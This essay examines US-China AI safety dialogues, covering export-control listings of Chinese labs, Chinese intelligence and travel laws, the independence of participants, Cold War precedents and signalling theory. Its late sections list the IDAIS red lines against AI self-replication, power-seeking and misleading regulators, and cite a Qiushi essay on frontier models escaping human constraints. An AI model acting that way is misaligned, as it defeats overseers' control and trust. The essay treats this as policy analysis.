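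Being on the Pentagon's list bars a company from future Defense Department contracts but does not impose formal sanctions, according to Ynet's *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (2026). It also does not create the licence requirements of the Entity List.

The Pentagon also keeps a list, under section 1286 of a 2019 defence law, of foreign institutions it accuses of problematic research activities, such as improper transfer of technology. Officials use it when they review applications for research funding. It is more relevant to universities such as Tsinghua than the section 1260H list, which is meant for businesses. The two lists have separate criteria, so a company's listing under section 1260H is not evidence that a university it works with is listed under section 1286. Critics who describe a participant's employer as "on a Pentagon list" should specify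 which list and which year.

### Intelligence finding or trade policy?

There are good reasons to take a listing seriously. The departments on the committee have access to classified intelligence and may keep the published reason short to protect their sources, so a lack of published evidence does not mean they had none. The rules require specific facts, so a university's general reputation would not be enough. BIS alleged that BAAI had already developed technology for defence, although the rules would have allowed a listing based on future risk alone. The listings of Zhipu and BAAI also came from administrations of different parties.

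But the US government also uses the Entity List to pursue other aims. The notice that added Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, largely because American policy towards India had changed. BIS justified their removal mainly by the benefits of closer cooperation with India on energy and critical minerals, and noted that India openly possesses nuclear weapons.

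Trade negotiations have had an even clearer effect on the "affiliates rule", which BIS issued in September 2025. The rule automatically extends the restrictions on certain listed bodies to companies they own at least half of. In November BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal with China. It was due to return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted (Egan, Fisch and colleagues, 2025, *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*).

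BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. The legal position of the Chinese subsidiaries changed without any new finding about them being needed. On the day the notice appeared, China's commerce ministry extended the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organisations for two months. The ministry linked its decision to the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

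For now, a company that BAAI owns but BIS has not named does not face BAAI's restrictions merely because of its owner, but it might if the rule returns. Since the rule is based on ownership, its return would not affect a university simply because its professors work with BAAI.

The suspension does not show that the accusation against BAAI was false, because it concerns the reach of listings, not the evidence behind them. The title of BIS's press release on the March 2025 additions, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), is a more direct reason for caution. If the government wanted to slow Chinese AI in general, it had a reason to list a leading laboratory even if the evidence of military work was thin. The listing is therefore weaker evidence of military work than it would be if the committee's only aim were to identify military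 suppliers.

BAAI's listing makes it more likely that the academy did some defence work, but does not show whether that work was a small contract or a major programme. The listing is weaker evidence than You Zheng's detailed account of military work at Tsinghua. An unlisted institution may also have done defence work. CASIA, for example, has won military AI contracts but appears in neither of the 2025 notices.

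### What a listing restricts

An Entity List entry restricts the supply of goods, software and technology but does not ban contact. Anyone who exports a covered item, sends it on from a third country, or transfers it within a country needs a BIS licence if a listed body is a party to the transaction. For Zhipu and BAAI, this requirement covers every item subject to the US export regulations, and BIS presumes that it will refuse the licence. A European organiser can also break the rules, for example by sending American software to BAAI from Berlin without a licence.

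A conversation is usually lawful. For example, an American researcher and Wang Zhongyuan do not need a licence to discuss which dangerous capabilities should lead a developer to stop training a model, because neither supplies anything that the regulations control. The American may need a licence to explain an unpublished technical method, since telling someone about controlled technology can count as exporting it. Organisers can deal with this by limiting the agenda to policy and published research.

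The regulations generally don't cover published papers, because anyone can read them. BAAI's researchers may download a paper, cite it and discuss it with its authors. The exclusion also broadly covers drafts that researchers send to co-authors or reviewers and intend to publish. American researchers can therefore write a safety paper with BAAI, but they would still need to be careful about any unpublished code or equipment they shared while writing it.

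A shared evaluation tool is harder to classify. An American laboratory that has written software to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks probably needs a licence to send the code privately to BAAI, but BAAI can generally use the code without a licence if the laboratory publishes it for everyone. An exemption for certain software and technology released for work on technical standards might cover a tool for a joint testing standard, but an organiser would need legal advice before relying on it.

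Sending the tool to one laboratory under strict conditions may therefore be illegal, while releasing it to the public is lawful. Public release could do more harm, because criminals and armed forces could use the tool too. Whether an exchange is legal under export law thus doesn't establish whether it is safe.

A donated chip counts as an export. An American who wanted to give BAAI an advanced processor for safety tests would need a licence and would probably not get one. BAAI's entry also covers some foreign-made products that depend on American technology, so the licence requirement might still apply if the chip were bought from a factory outside the United States. Zhipu's original entry lacks this provision.

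US export controls also cover remote access to advanced chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, these chips have needed a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule applies whether or not the companies are on the Entity List.

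### How organisers and governments have responded

The meetings continued after BAAI was listed, although The Wire China predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to cooperate on the risks of AI. IDAIS met in Shanghai four months later, and people from Huawei, which has been on the list since 2019, attended the Singapore exchange in 2026. BAAI was not a partner for the Shanghai meeting, but that may be due more to the location than to the listing, since both Chinese partners were local institutions.

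The most useful advice on what to discuss came two weeks after Zhipu's listing, in RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). RAND, an American research organisation, warns that much safety technology could also make AI more capable:

- Training a model on human ratings can make it follow democratic values or Communist Party ideology.
- A test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks can help a developer train that ability.
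- Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help developers who are short of advanced chips.

RAND also argues that making AI safer could encourage China to use it in riskier military settings, much as better brakes might encourage someone to drive faster. It therefore recommends that governments focus on risk management, incident reporting, "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and how to run safety institutes. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form.

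RAND accepts that Chinese researchers can make most of the same technical discoveries themselves, but argues that a delay of even a few months could matter if AI progress speeds up. Its advice has the advantage of not depending on who is on a list, since an unpublished technique could help the PLA whether an American gave it to BAAI or to a laboratory that Commerce had never considered.

RAND argues for keeping up contact by citing the Cold War, when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union that helped prevent unauthorised nuclear launches. Earlier contact between experts had made this possible, and a lack of such contact made similar cooperation with China and Pakistan harder. On this view, organisers should keep meeting researchers from listed institutions but choose the topics carefully.

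Chinese companies and officials want Washington to go further. Chinese contacts at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026 requested removal from US lists more often than any other goodwill gesture, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Some argued that restrictions on computing power also harm safety because laboratories with fewer resources do less testing, though they have an obvious interest in making that argument. The request did not include Huawei, because it regards its listing as permanent.

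Graylin suggests that the United States remove a few less sensitive companies from the list on a trial basis and with conditions. He points out that Washington could reverse the decision and check whether China did what it had agreed to do. Sceptics answer that China would gain real technology in return for goodwill. How much it gained would depend on which companies were removed. Removing BAAI would make ordinary American software and equipment easier for it to obtain, but separate controls on the most advanced chips would still apply.

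## Whether participants can speak independently: legal duties, controls and observed dissent

Who employs a professor, what the professor may say, and what the professor thinks are separate questions. Nearly all the recurring Chinese participants have state employers, so employment doesn't show which of them speak freely. The rules on speech and travel are better evidence, as is what Chinese scientists have said when official policy left them a choice.

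### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to demand the help they need. Both articles cover a professor at Tsinghua, but specialists disagree about what the agencies can make such a person do.

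*Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (Tanner, 2017) gave the broad reading a few weeks after the law passed. China's 2014 counter-espionage law had required citizens to prevent and stop spying against China, whereas the new law obliged them to help China's own agencies gather information. It does not define "intelligence" or give people an explicit right to refuse. Article 28 punishes anyone who obstructs intelligence work, with penalties from discipline by an employer to 15 days' detention or criminal prosecution, but it does not specify whether declining to help counts as obstruction. The US government's counterintelligence centre similarly warned in a bulletin that Chinese laws might compel Chinese employees of American companies to assist (NCSC, 2023).

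Gu Bin, a Chinese law professor, replied to such warnings that Article 7 does not authorise "pre-emptive spying" and that intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat (2019) answered that citizens would still have to help at some stage, so Gu had conceded the main point. Jeremy Daum, an American specialist in Chinese law, made a better case for the narrow reading in *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, And Why it Doesn't Matter* (2024). He pointed out that the law penalises obstruction but has no mechanism for enforcing the general duty to help. Article 11 also suggests that "intelligence" mainly means information about foreign-linked threats to China. Even so, Daum accepted that a Chinese citizen would find it hard to resist a direct request.

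The dispute over wording may matter less than it seems. In *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief for the Swedish National China Centre, Carlsson (2025) argues that the duty existed in practice before 2017, and that people would find it hard to refuse even without a statute because of the party-state's power over them. Article 27 gives people a right to complain about abuses, but Tanner found no procedure for suspending an improper demand.

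The law mainly affects the confidentiality of the dialogues. If an intelligence officer asked a participant what the Americans had said over dinner, the participant would probably have to answer. Organisers should therefore assume that any remark may reach the Chinese government. This matters little in Track 2 talks, where people on both sides often brief officials anyway. There is no public evidence that any of the nine recurring participants has received such a request, though the law would also require them to keep it secret.

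The law does not require scientists to take a particular position on AI risk. An agency could perhaps use its powers to make someone repeat an official position, but that is conjecture.

### Secrecy

The laws against disclosure probably affect what participants say more than the duty to help intelligence officers does. Carlsson reports that the counter-espionage law, as revised in 2023, forbids passing on any information that concerns national security. China has also created a category of "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets but could do harm if leaked. Under rules from 2017, spreading fabricated or distorted information that endangers state security is an offence related to espionage. Officials have described foreign accounts of China's human rights record in similar terms.

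The scope of each of these laws is unclear. Suppose a researcher in Shanghai finds that a Chinese company's unreleased model can help someone make a pathogen. The researcher can't easily tell whether describing the result to foreigners in London would be a crime, so the cautious choice is to discuss only published work. So a participant can be sincere about a danger and still leave out the facts foreigners would most like to know.

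### Party supervision, meetings and travel

Chinese law gives Party committees at universities power over appointments. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, adds that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. Any claim that a committee clears particular remarks is conjecture.

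Chinese universities need official approval to host international conferences. A 2016 law also generally requires a foreign non-profit without a registered office in China to work through a Chinese partner. This may partly explain why the Safe AI Forum held its Shanghai meeting with two state-backed institutions, although any organiser would have wanted local hosts.

China's 2012 exit and entry law allows officials to stop citizens, including scientists, from leaving the country if they might endanger national security. More detailed State Council rules took effect on 15 September 2026. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the new rules permit an exit ban on a citizen who breaks rules such as those on exporting technology, if the conduct may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in *China imposes travel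 curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that outsiders will learn how widely Beijing applies the rules only when cases appear.

Reported travel restrictions go well beyond bans on people who have broken a rule. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials were discouraging leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers from visiting the United States. Officials told those who went anyway to report their plans beforehand and to describe afterwards whom they had met. During 2026 some top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, began to need approval for any foreign trip. On 28 September Bloomberg reported that officials had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children needed approval too, even for short visits. Officials had become more concerned about losing technology and talent after Meta agreed to buy Manus,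 according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and the outlets in Taiwan, South Korea and Ukraine that repeated its story did not confirm it independently. The story describes a requirement for approval, not a general ban, and 黃 notes that it is unclear whether the requirement covers the families of all restricted staff. Some of the commentary is speculation, such as the suggestion, relayed by 吳 (2026) in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, that officials want to prevent whole households from fleeing.

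The reports concern company staff, but *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026) notes that similar controls had applied to university researchers and nuclear scientists for longer. Several dialogue participants therefore probably needed permission to travel well before 2025. It is not publicly known whether officials have ever refused one of them. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined the Capitol panel by video, which is consistent with a travel restriction, but also with a busy schedule and a 13-hour flight.

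These controls probably affect who attends more than what each person says. An official who approves trips can turn down applicants who might cause embarrassment, without having to write anyone's speech. Those who do travel have reason to be careful, because they will want permission again the following year.

### What Chinese scientists disagree about

Within these limits, prominent Chinese scientists hold quite different views on extreme risks. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese AI, compares the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo. Zhang is the Tsinghua veteran whose team took on the military's combat project. The table also includes Andrew Yao and Zeng.

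| Scientist | View of the danger | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | AI will eliminate humanity if people do nothing | International coordination on safety research and governance |
| Zeng Yi | Warnings of extinction are not exaggerated, though well-designed machines might be altruistic | A halt to superintelligence |
| Huang Tiejun | AI may do everything people can do, and much faster, by about 2045 | A six-month pause in 2023; more recently, faster work on defences |
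| Zhou Bowen | Work on safety has fallen behind work on capability | Advance both at the same rate |
| Zhang Bo | People had already lost control of fairly simple AI by 2022 | Legal limits on misuse, and evaluation throughout development |

Huang signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he was arguing for stronger defences rather than limits on AI's capabilities. Zhou wants safety and capability to advance together, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Huang's academy has produced little safety research, according to Logogram. Zhang Bo doubts that complete control of AI is possible, because he thinks an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative. As chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, he also has a commercial reason to stress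 the risks.

People reciting a government text would be unlikely to contradict one another this much. Some of the work is also too muddled to look like a polished official message. In a 2021 paper, Huang and six co-authors proposed using evolutionary algorithms to give AI human values, then wrote in the next paragraph that recreating human values this way would be extremely difficult.

Most of the statements that Logogram collected were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many came from speeches to Chinese audiences. Yao, too, gave his warning about elimination at a conference in Shanghai. The main purpose was therefore probably not to persuade foreigners that China is cautious. But Logogram thinks some experts may comment on safety largely to present themselves as members of a far-sighted global elite.

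Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party's guidelines, and they have the most room to disagree when the leadership has not yet settled on a position, as was largely true of extreme AI risk. Differences over superintelligence therefore show that scientists can argue about an open question, but not that anyone could oppose a decision the leadership has already made. Zeng's support for a halt comes closest to such opposition, since the government's priority has been rapid development. But there is no known case in which one of the nine recurring participants used a dialogue to criticise a specific decision by China's leaders.

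Chinese participants and their foreign colleagues can also agree on less than it appears, because "AI safety" has a wider meaning in Chinese policy. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and censorship, examined official standards released in March 2025 that require developers to test models with at least 2,000 questions and to guard against 31 risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024 contributed to the standards, as did two scientists who had co-written a paper on international AI safety with Western researchers. A Chinese participant who calls for safety testing may therefore mean testing whether a model helps with bioweapons, whether it supports Taiwanese democracy, or both. Organisers can ask which tests the speaker means.

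### How China came to have a safety institute

The origins of CnAISDA are better evidence that some participants pursue their own aims. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its origins from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. They describe Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng as policy entrepreneurs, people who promote an idea until a government adopts it.

Chinese scientists had voiced concern about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. After Britain and the United States announced safety institutes in November 2023, several of these scientists began to want a Chinese one. Max Tegmark raised the subject at BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. The next month, the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety but did not promise an institute.

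Rival groups then competed for the role. New institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent China's safety institute. Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Months passed without an official announcement. CnAISDA appeared in Paris in February 2025. The hosts were Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's in Shanghai, and Fu presented it to the foreign public.

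This looks like competition among people with their own ambitions, and it would be a strange way for a government to carry out a plan it had already made. However, Singer and colleagues describe public positioning and rival bids more than direct lobbying. They do not reproduce any proposal from Yao, Xue or Fu to the leadership, so it is uncertain how much the three changed the government's mind.

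Singer and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation for the government's support, which they think "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". CnAISDA's form fits this explanation, because the network mainly represents China abroad and does not test Chinese models or restrict their developers. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order. A later article by the same researchers, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, reports that an official from the state planning agency had publicly confirmed the government's backing, but that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget.

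Both explanations can be true. The scientists wanted an institution concerned with catastrophic risk, and the government wanted to be represented at meetings of safety institutes. CnAISDA served both purposes and required the government to give up very little. A proposal to let it delay a Chinese company's model would have been a much harder test of the scientists' influence.

Fu's article announcing the network shows why some disagreements are poor evidence of independence. She argued that open-source AI is safer in some ways because outsiders can find its faults, and she challenged Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. She may well believe her argument, but it suited Chinese industry, since many of China's leading models are open-source, and she took no risk at home by challenging a Canadian researcher.

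### American participants' military ties

American participants have military ties as well, as defenders of the dialogues point out. A former Pentagon official has led the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua talks. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, one of whose researchers had signed an IDAIS statement. Those ceilings are far above the roughly $15 million for Zhang Bo's combat project. If an employer's military contract disqualified a speaker, few people from the leading American laboratories could attend.

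American and Chinese laboratories differ more in what they can do when they disagree with the armed forces. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

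The government punished Anthropic for the conditions it set for the Pentagon, and one court has so far allowed the punishment. But the company stated its objections publicly, sued the government, won part of the argument and stayed in business under the same management.

A Chinese laboratory could quietly decline to bid for a PLA contract, and some may do so, but it would have much more trouble fighting a demand in public. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies sue government bodies, but not over acts of state in areas such as national defence. The laboratory might also struggle to find a lawyer, since rules from 2016 punish lawyers for statements or actions that officials consider a threat to national security, as Tanner notes. At a state-backed laboratory such as BAAI, the authorities could probably replace the director before a dispute reached court. No Chinese AI laboratory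 is known to have publicly refused the military's terms.

Individuals on the Chinese side also risk much more by disagreeing openly, although military ties are common on both sides. An American researcher whose salary depends on Pentagon money may well keep quiet about it, but can resign, criticise the Pentagon in a newspaper and fly to Beijing for a conference without asking the government's permission to leave the country.

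### Soviet scientists and the Pugwash conferences

People who defend talks with supervised scientists often cite the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. *Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, makes the fullest case for the conferences' influence, drawing on interviews and Soviet archives.

The Soviet delegates were not independent. The Academy of Sciences assembled the delegations, and the Party's Central Committee approved them. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who became the country's best-known dissident, could not travel to the West until 1988. Soviet delegates defended their government's positions in public sessions and were sometimes more candid in private.

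Evangelista nevertheless argues that these scientists helped to change Soviet policy on missile defence. In the mid-1960s Soviet leaders thought missile defence was obviously a good thing, and Premier Alexei Kosygin told President Johnson so in 1967. American scientists had argued at Pugwash since 1964 that such defences would lead each side to build more missiles to overcome them. Soviet colleagues such as Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Academy, came to take the argument seriously and passed it on to officials at home. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

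There are other explanations for the change. The system around Moscow was expensive and did not work well, and the United States had started a programme that the Soviet Union would have struggled to match. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth explain the end of the Cold War mainly by Soviet economic decline and are sceptical of accounts that treat ideas as the main cause. On their approach, scientists' arguments succeed when leaders already need to save money.

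In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy to install seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Soviet governments had resisted foreign monitoring on their territory for decades. The arrangement depended heavily on Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev and had done military research himself. It came out of the same network of contacts as Pugwash, though it was not a Pugwash project. Soviet economic trouble gave Gorbachev a reason to want arms control, but it does not explain why he accepted this experiment from a private American group.

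Soviet scientists had military ties and were vetted by a one-party state, but they still took foreign arguments home and sometimes persuaded their leaders. The comparison with Chinese AI scientists holds in that important respect but is weaker in others. The Soviet government owned every Soviet nuclear weapon, so scientists had only the leadership to convince. In China, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build many of the most advanced models, and their executives also have access to the leadership. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang within weeks of releasing the company's R1 model. Chinese leaders also expect AI to produce economic growth, whereas Soviet leaders had no commercial reason to build more warheads.

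Evangelista could check scientists' recollections against Soviet records, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can yet do the same for Yao or Xue. Claims about their private influence therefore rest on interviews and inference. China's history with Pugwash also suggests that such contacts may not last. A Chinese physicist attended the first conference in 1957, but Chinese scientists stayed away from the early 1960s until the mid-1980s.

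### Independence and influence

Evangelista explained the Soviet cases by arguing that a centralised state gives outsiders few ways to reach its leaders, but that an adviser who does reach them can have a large effect. Velikhov had that access because the leadership trusted him. Sakharov was far more independent, and officials punished him for it. They removed him from secret work after he published an essay in 1968 and banished him to the city of Gorky in 1980.

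Chinese participants face a milder version of the same choice. Xue can reach the State Council because it appointed him, and Fu can explain foreign concerns to diplomats because she used to be one. Both would risk that access by attacking a government decision in front of foreigners. Yao may have slightly more freedom, since his reputation does not depend on an official post and punishing him would embarrass Beijing. This is a guess, because he has never publicly tested that freedom.

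Closeness to the state therefore lowers independence most on questions the leadership has settled, such as Taiwan, censorship or the PLA's use of AI. A participant's defence of Chinese policy on these subjects deserves little weight, because the participant could hardly say anything else. On questions that remain open, such as how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, the published disagreements suggest that senior scientists can largely say what they think. A trusted adviser also has the best chance of affecting policy on these open questions.

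Distance from the state does not guarantee candour either. A junior researcher with no official post has less access to lose, but also lacks the protection of a famous name or friends in the ministries, and a Party committee can end his or her career without attracting notice abroad.

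## Whether participants' statements predict state policy

A scientist's sincere statements can still be a poor predictor of government policy. Foreign officials care more about whether China would accept limits on frontier AI (the most capable models) if the United States did too than about whether Andrew Yao fears extinction. Economists and political scientists have studied how much one side can learn from what the other says, and their work suggests giving the participants' statements some weight, but not much.

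### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a message that the sender loses nothing by sending and is not bound by. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that cheap talk can still be informative, and that it conveys more when the two sides' interests are closer together. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can trust each other's hand signals, because neither wants a crash. A buyer who tells a seller "I can't pay more" deserves less trust, because he would say it whether or not it was true. The United States and China are in both situations. Neither government wants an AI system that nobody controls, but each would gain if the other alone slowed its AI development.

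A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what the act implies, because the act is expensive or hard to reverse. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, distinguished two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997):

- **Tying hands** means making it costly to back down later. A leader might make a public promise that voters would punish him for breaking. The promise costs him nothing if he keeps it.
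- **Sinking costs** means paying at once. A leader might move troops to a border, and he can't recover the expense whatever happens next.

In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely because they can't easily retreat.

Xi Jinping would find it harder than an elected leader to make a credible promise on AI, because voters could not remove him for breaking it. Jessica Chen Weiss argued in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013) that Chinese leaders can still make their commitments credible by allowing nationalist protests, which are risky to stop once they have started. But China has no comparable popular movement for limits on AI. To convince other governments, Beijing would therefore probably have to spend money, slow its AI development or give up some secrecy when it made the promise.

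### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing would accept limits on frontier AI. A group of senior Chinese scientists then signs a statement in favour of limits. The official puts the probability of such a statement at 0.8 if Beijing would accept limits and 0.6 if it would not, because the scientists might well sign anyway. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

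(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36 per cent

Now suppose that, instead of the scientists' statement, the official sees Beijing hold back a leading Chinese model for several months because it failed a safety test. The official puts the probability of this at 0.5 if Beijing would accept limits and 0.1 if it would not:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 68 per cent

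The act is much stronger evidence because it is 5 times as likely if the government is sincere than if it is not, whereas the statement is only 1.33 times as likely. This is true even though a sincere government is less likely to take the act (0.5) than its scientists are to sign a statement (0.8). The absence of an act is also evidence, because the estimate falls from 30 to about 19 per cent if the official waits long enough for these probabilities to apply and Beijing never holds back a model.

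Counting each repeated statement as separate evidence can mislead an official. Five independent statements with the same probabilities would raise the estimate to 64 per cent, almost as high as the costly act does. The IDAIS meetings have produced five statements, but many of the same people signed them. Someone who signed the first was likely to sign the second whatever Beijing intended, so the later statements add little evidence of its intentions.

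### The mouthpiece dilemma

The probability that a participant would call for limits depends on whether that participant speaks for Beijing. Mouthpieces say what Beijing wants foreigners to hear. A government willing to accept limits might have them call for limits, but so might one that hoped to slow down only the United States. Independent participants give their own opinion and would probably call for limits under either government. In both cases, the ratio of the probabilities under the two governments is close to 1, so the statement reveals little about what Beijing would accept.

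Statements are more informative if the speaker is in between. An adviser with sincere opinions and access to ministers might speak more boldly after learning that the ministers were receptive. The views that the authorities allow to be aired also reveal a little. On 9 January 2026 People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published a conversation with Zeng Yi about superintelligence, less than three months after he signed a call to prohibit its development. Officials evidently did not treat the subject as forbidden, but the conversation does not show that they agreed with him.

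Critics and defenders of the dialogues both tend to be inconsistent about whether the Chinese scientists speak for the state. Critics dismiss the scientists' warnings as Beijing's propaganda, but also cite China's rapid AI development as proof that Beijing ignores its scientists. Defenders call the scientists independent when someone raises their official posts, but also cite their signatures as evidence that China takes AI risk seriously.

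Critics can consistently argue that the Party may let scientists warn foreigners because the warnings could slow down American companies, while ignoring the same warnings at home. If so, Beijing should welcome American proposals to slow down, or at least avoid attacking them. Defenders can also be consistent if they treat the statements as evidence of scientific opinion in China and look elsewhere for evidence of policy.

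### What the participants have called for

The IDAIS statements have become more specific over time. In Oxford in October 2023, the signatories asked governments to register the most capable models and to set red lines that would trigger a system's shutdown. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

The Beijing statement of March 2024 defined the red lines. The signatories wanted no AI system to:

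- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

The Venice statement of September 2024 proposed national authorities to detect and respond to AI incidents, an international body to coordinate those authorities, and research on how countries could verify each other's safety claims. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 called on developers to give the authorities convincing evidence that powerful models are safe before deploying them. The London statement of April 2026 focused on cyberattacks and biological misuse.

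None of these documents calls for a general halt to AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the superintelligence statement, which goes further. Its signatories, including Xue Lan and Zeng, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The statement is the clearest test of whether participants' views predict policy, because governments would have to give something up to adopt it.

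### Beijing's record in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that a significant part of this long list of risks concerns extreme ones such as loss of human control. The framework is guidance and does not bind developers, but officials are using it to plan technical standards. Those standards could have practical effects because the CAC already requires developers to register and test models before release. For most of the past five years, the tests dealt mainly with political content.

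Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume official AI talks, though China's foreign ministry gave no details of the agenda. Three months earlier, Fu Ying, a regular participant in the dialogues, had publicly called for something similar. Concordia AI reports that she urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi summed up official policy by comparing AI to a legendary horse that can run a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day. He wanted the horse to run both fast and steadily, and Xinhua added that without reins it might become a wild horse beyond human control.

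In September several American AI executives again called for slowing development of the most capable models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated approach. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), a newsletter article from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank.

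The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk at about the same time. Rao (2026) drew attention to the combination in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Chen's first concern was political security, not runaway machines. He warned that a convincing fake video or recording of a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. According to Lee, he recommended stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology, but he did not recommend slowing AI development.

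Later that month Xi visited Washington. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lee notes that neither agreed to slow anything down. Before the visit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way.

On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan, 2026), an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*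 (jacquesthibs, 2026). *Qiushi*'s website republished the passage on 27 November.

The rest of the essay is much less dramatic. Qing Yuan wants countries to set safety red lines, but doesn't define any, and to leave room for industry to innovate. The essay recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Frontier AI is not among them, so cooperation on the danger Qing Yuan describes as most alarming would apparently come later. As jacquesthibs points out, the passage may also be the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

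### Agreement, disagreement and sequence

The table matches each major state act or official text with the closest earlier position that participants had taken.

| State act or text | Closest earlier position of participants | Agreement | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Beijing statement, March 2024 | On the danger of losing control, but the framework sets no binding limits | Participants, by 18 months |
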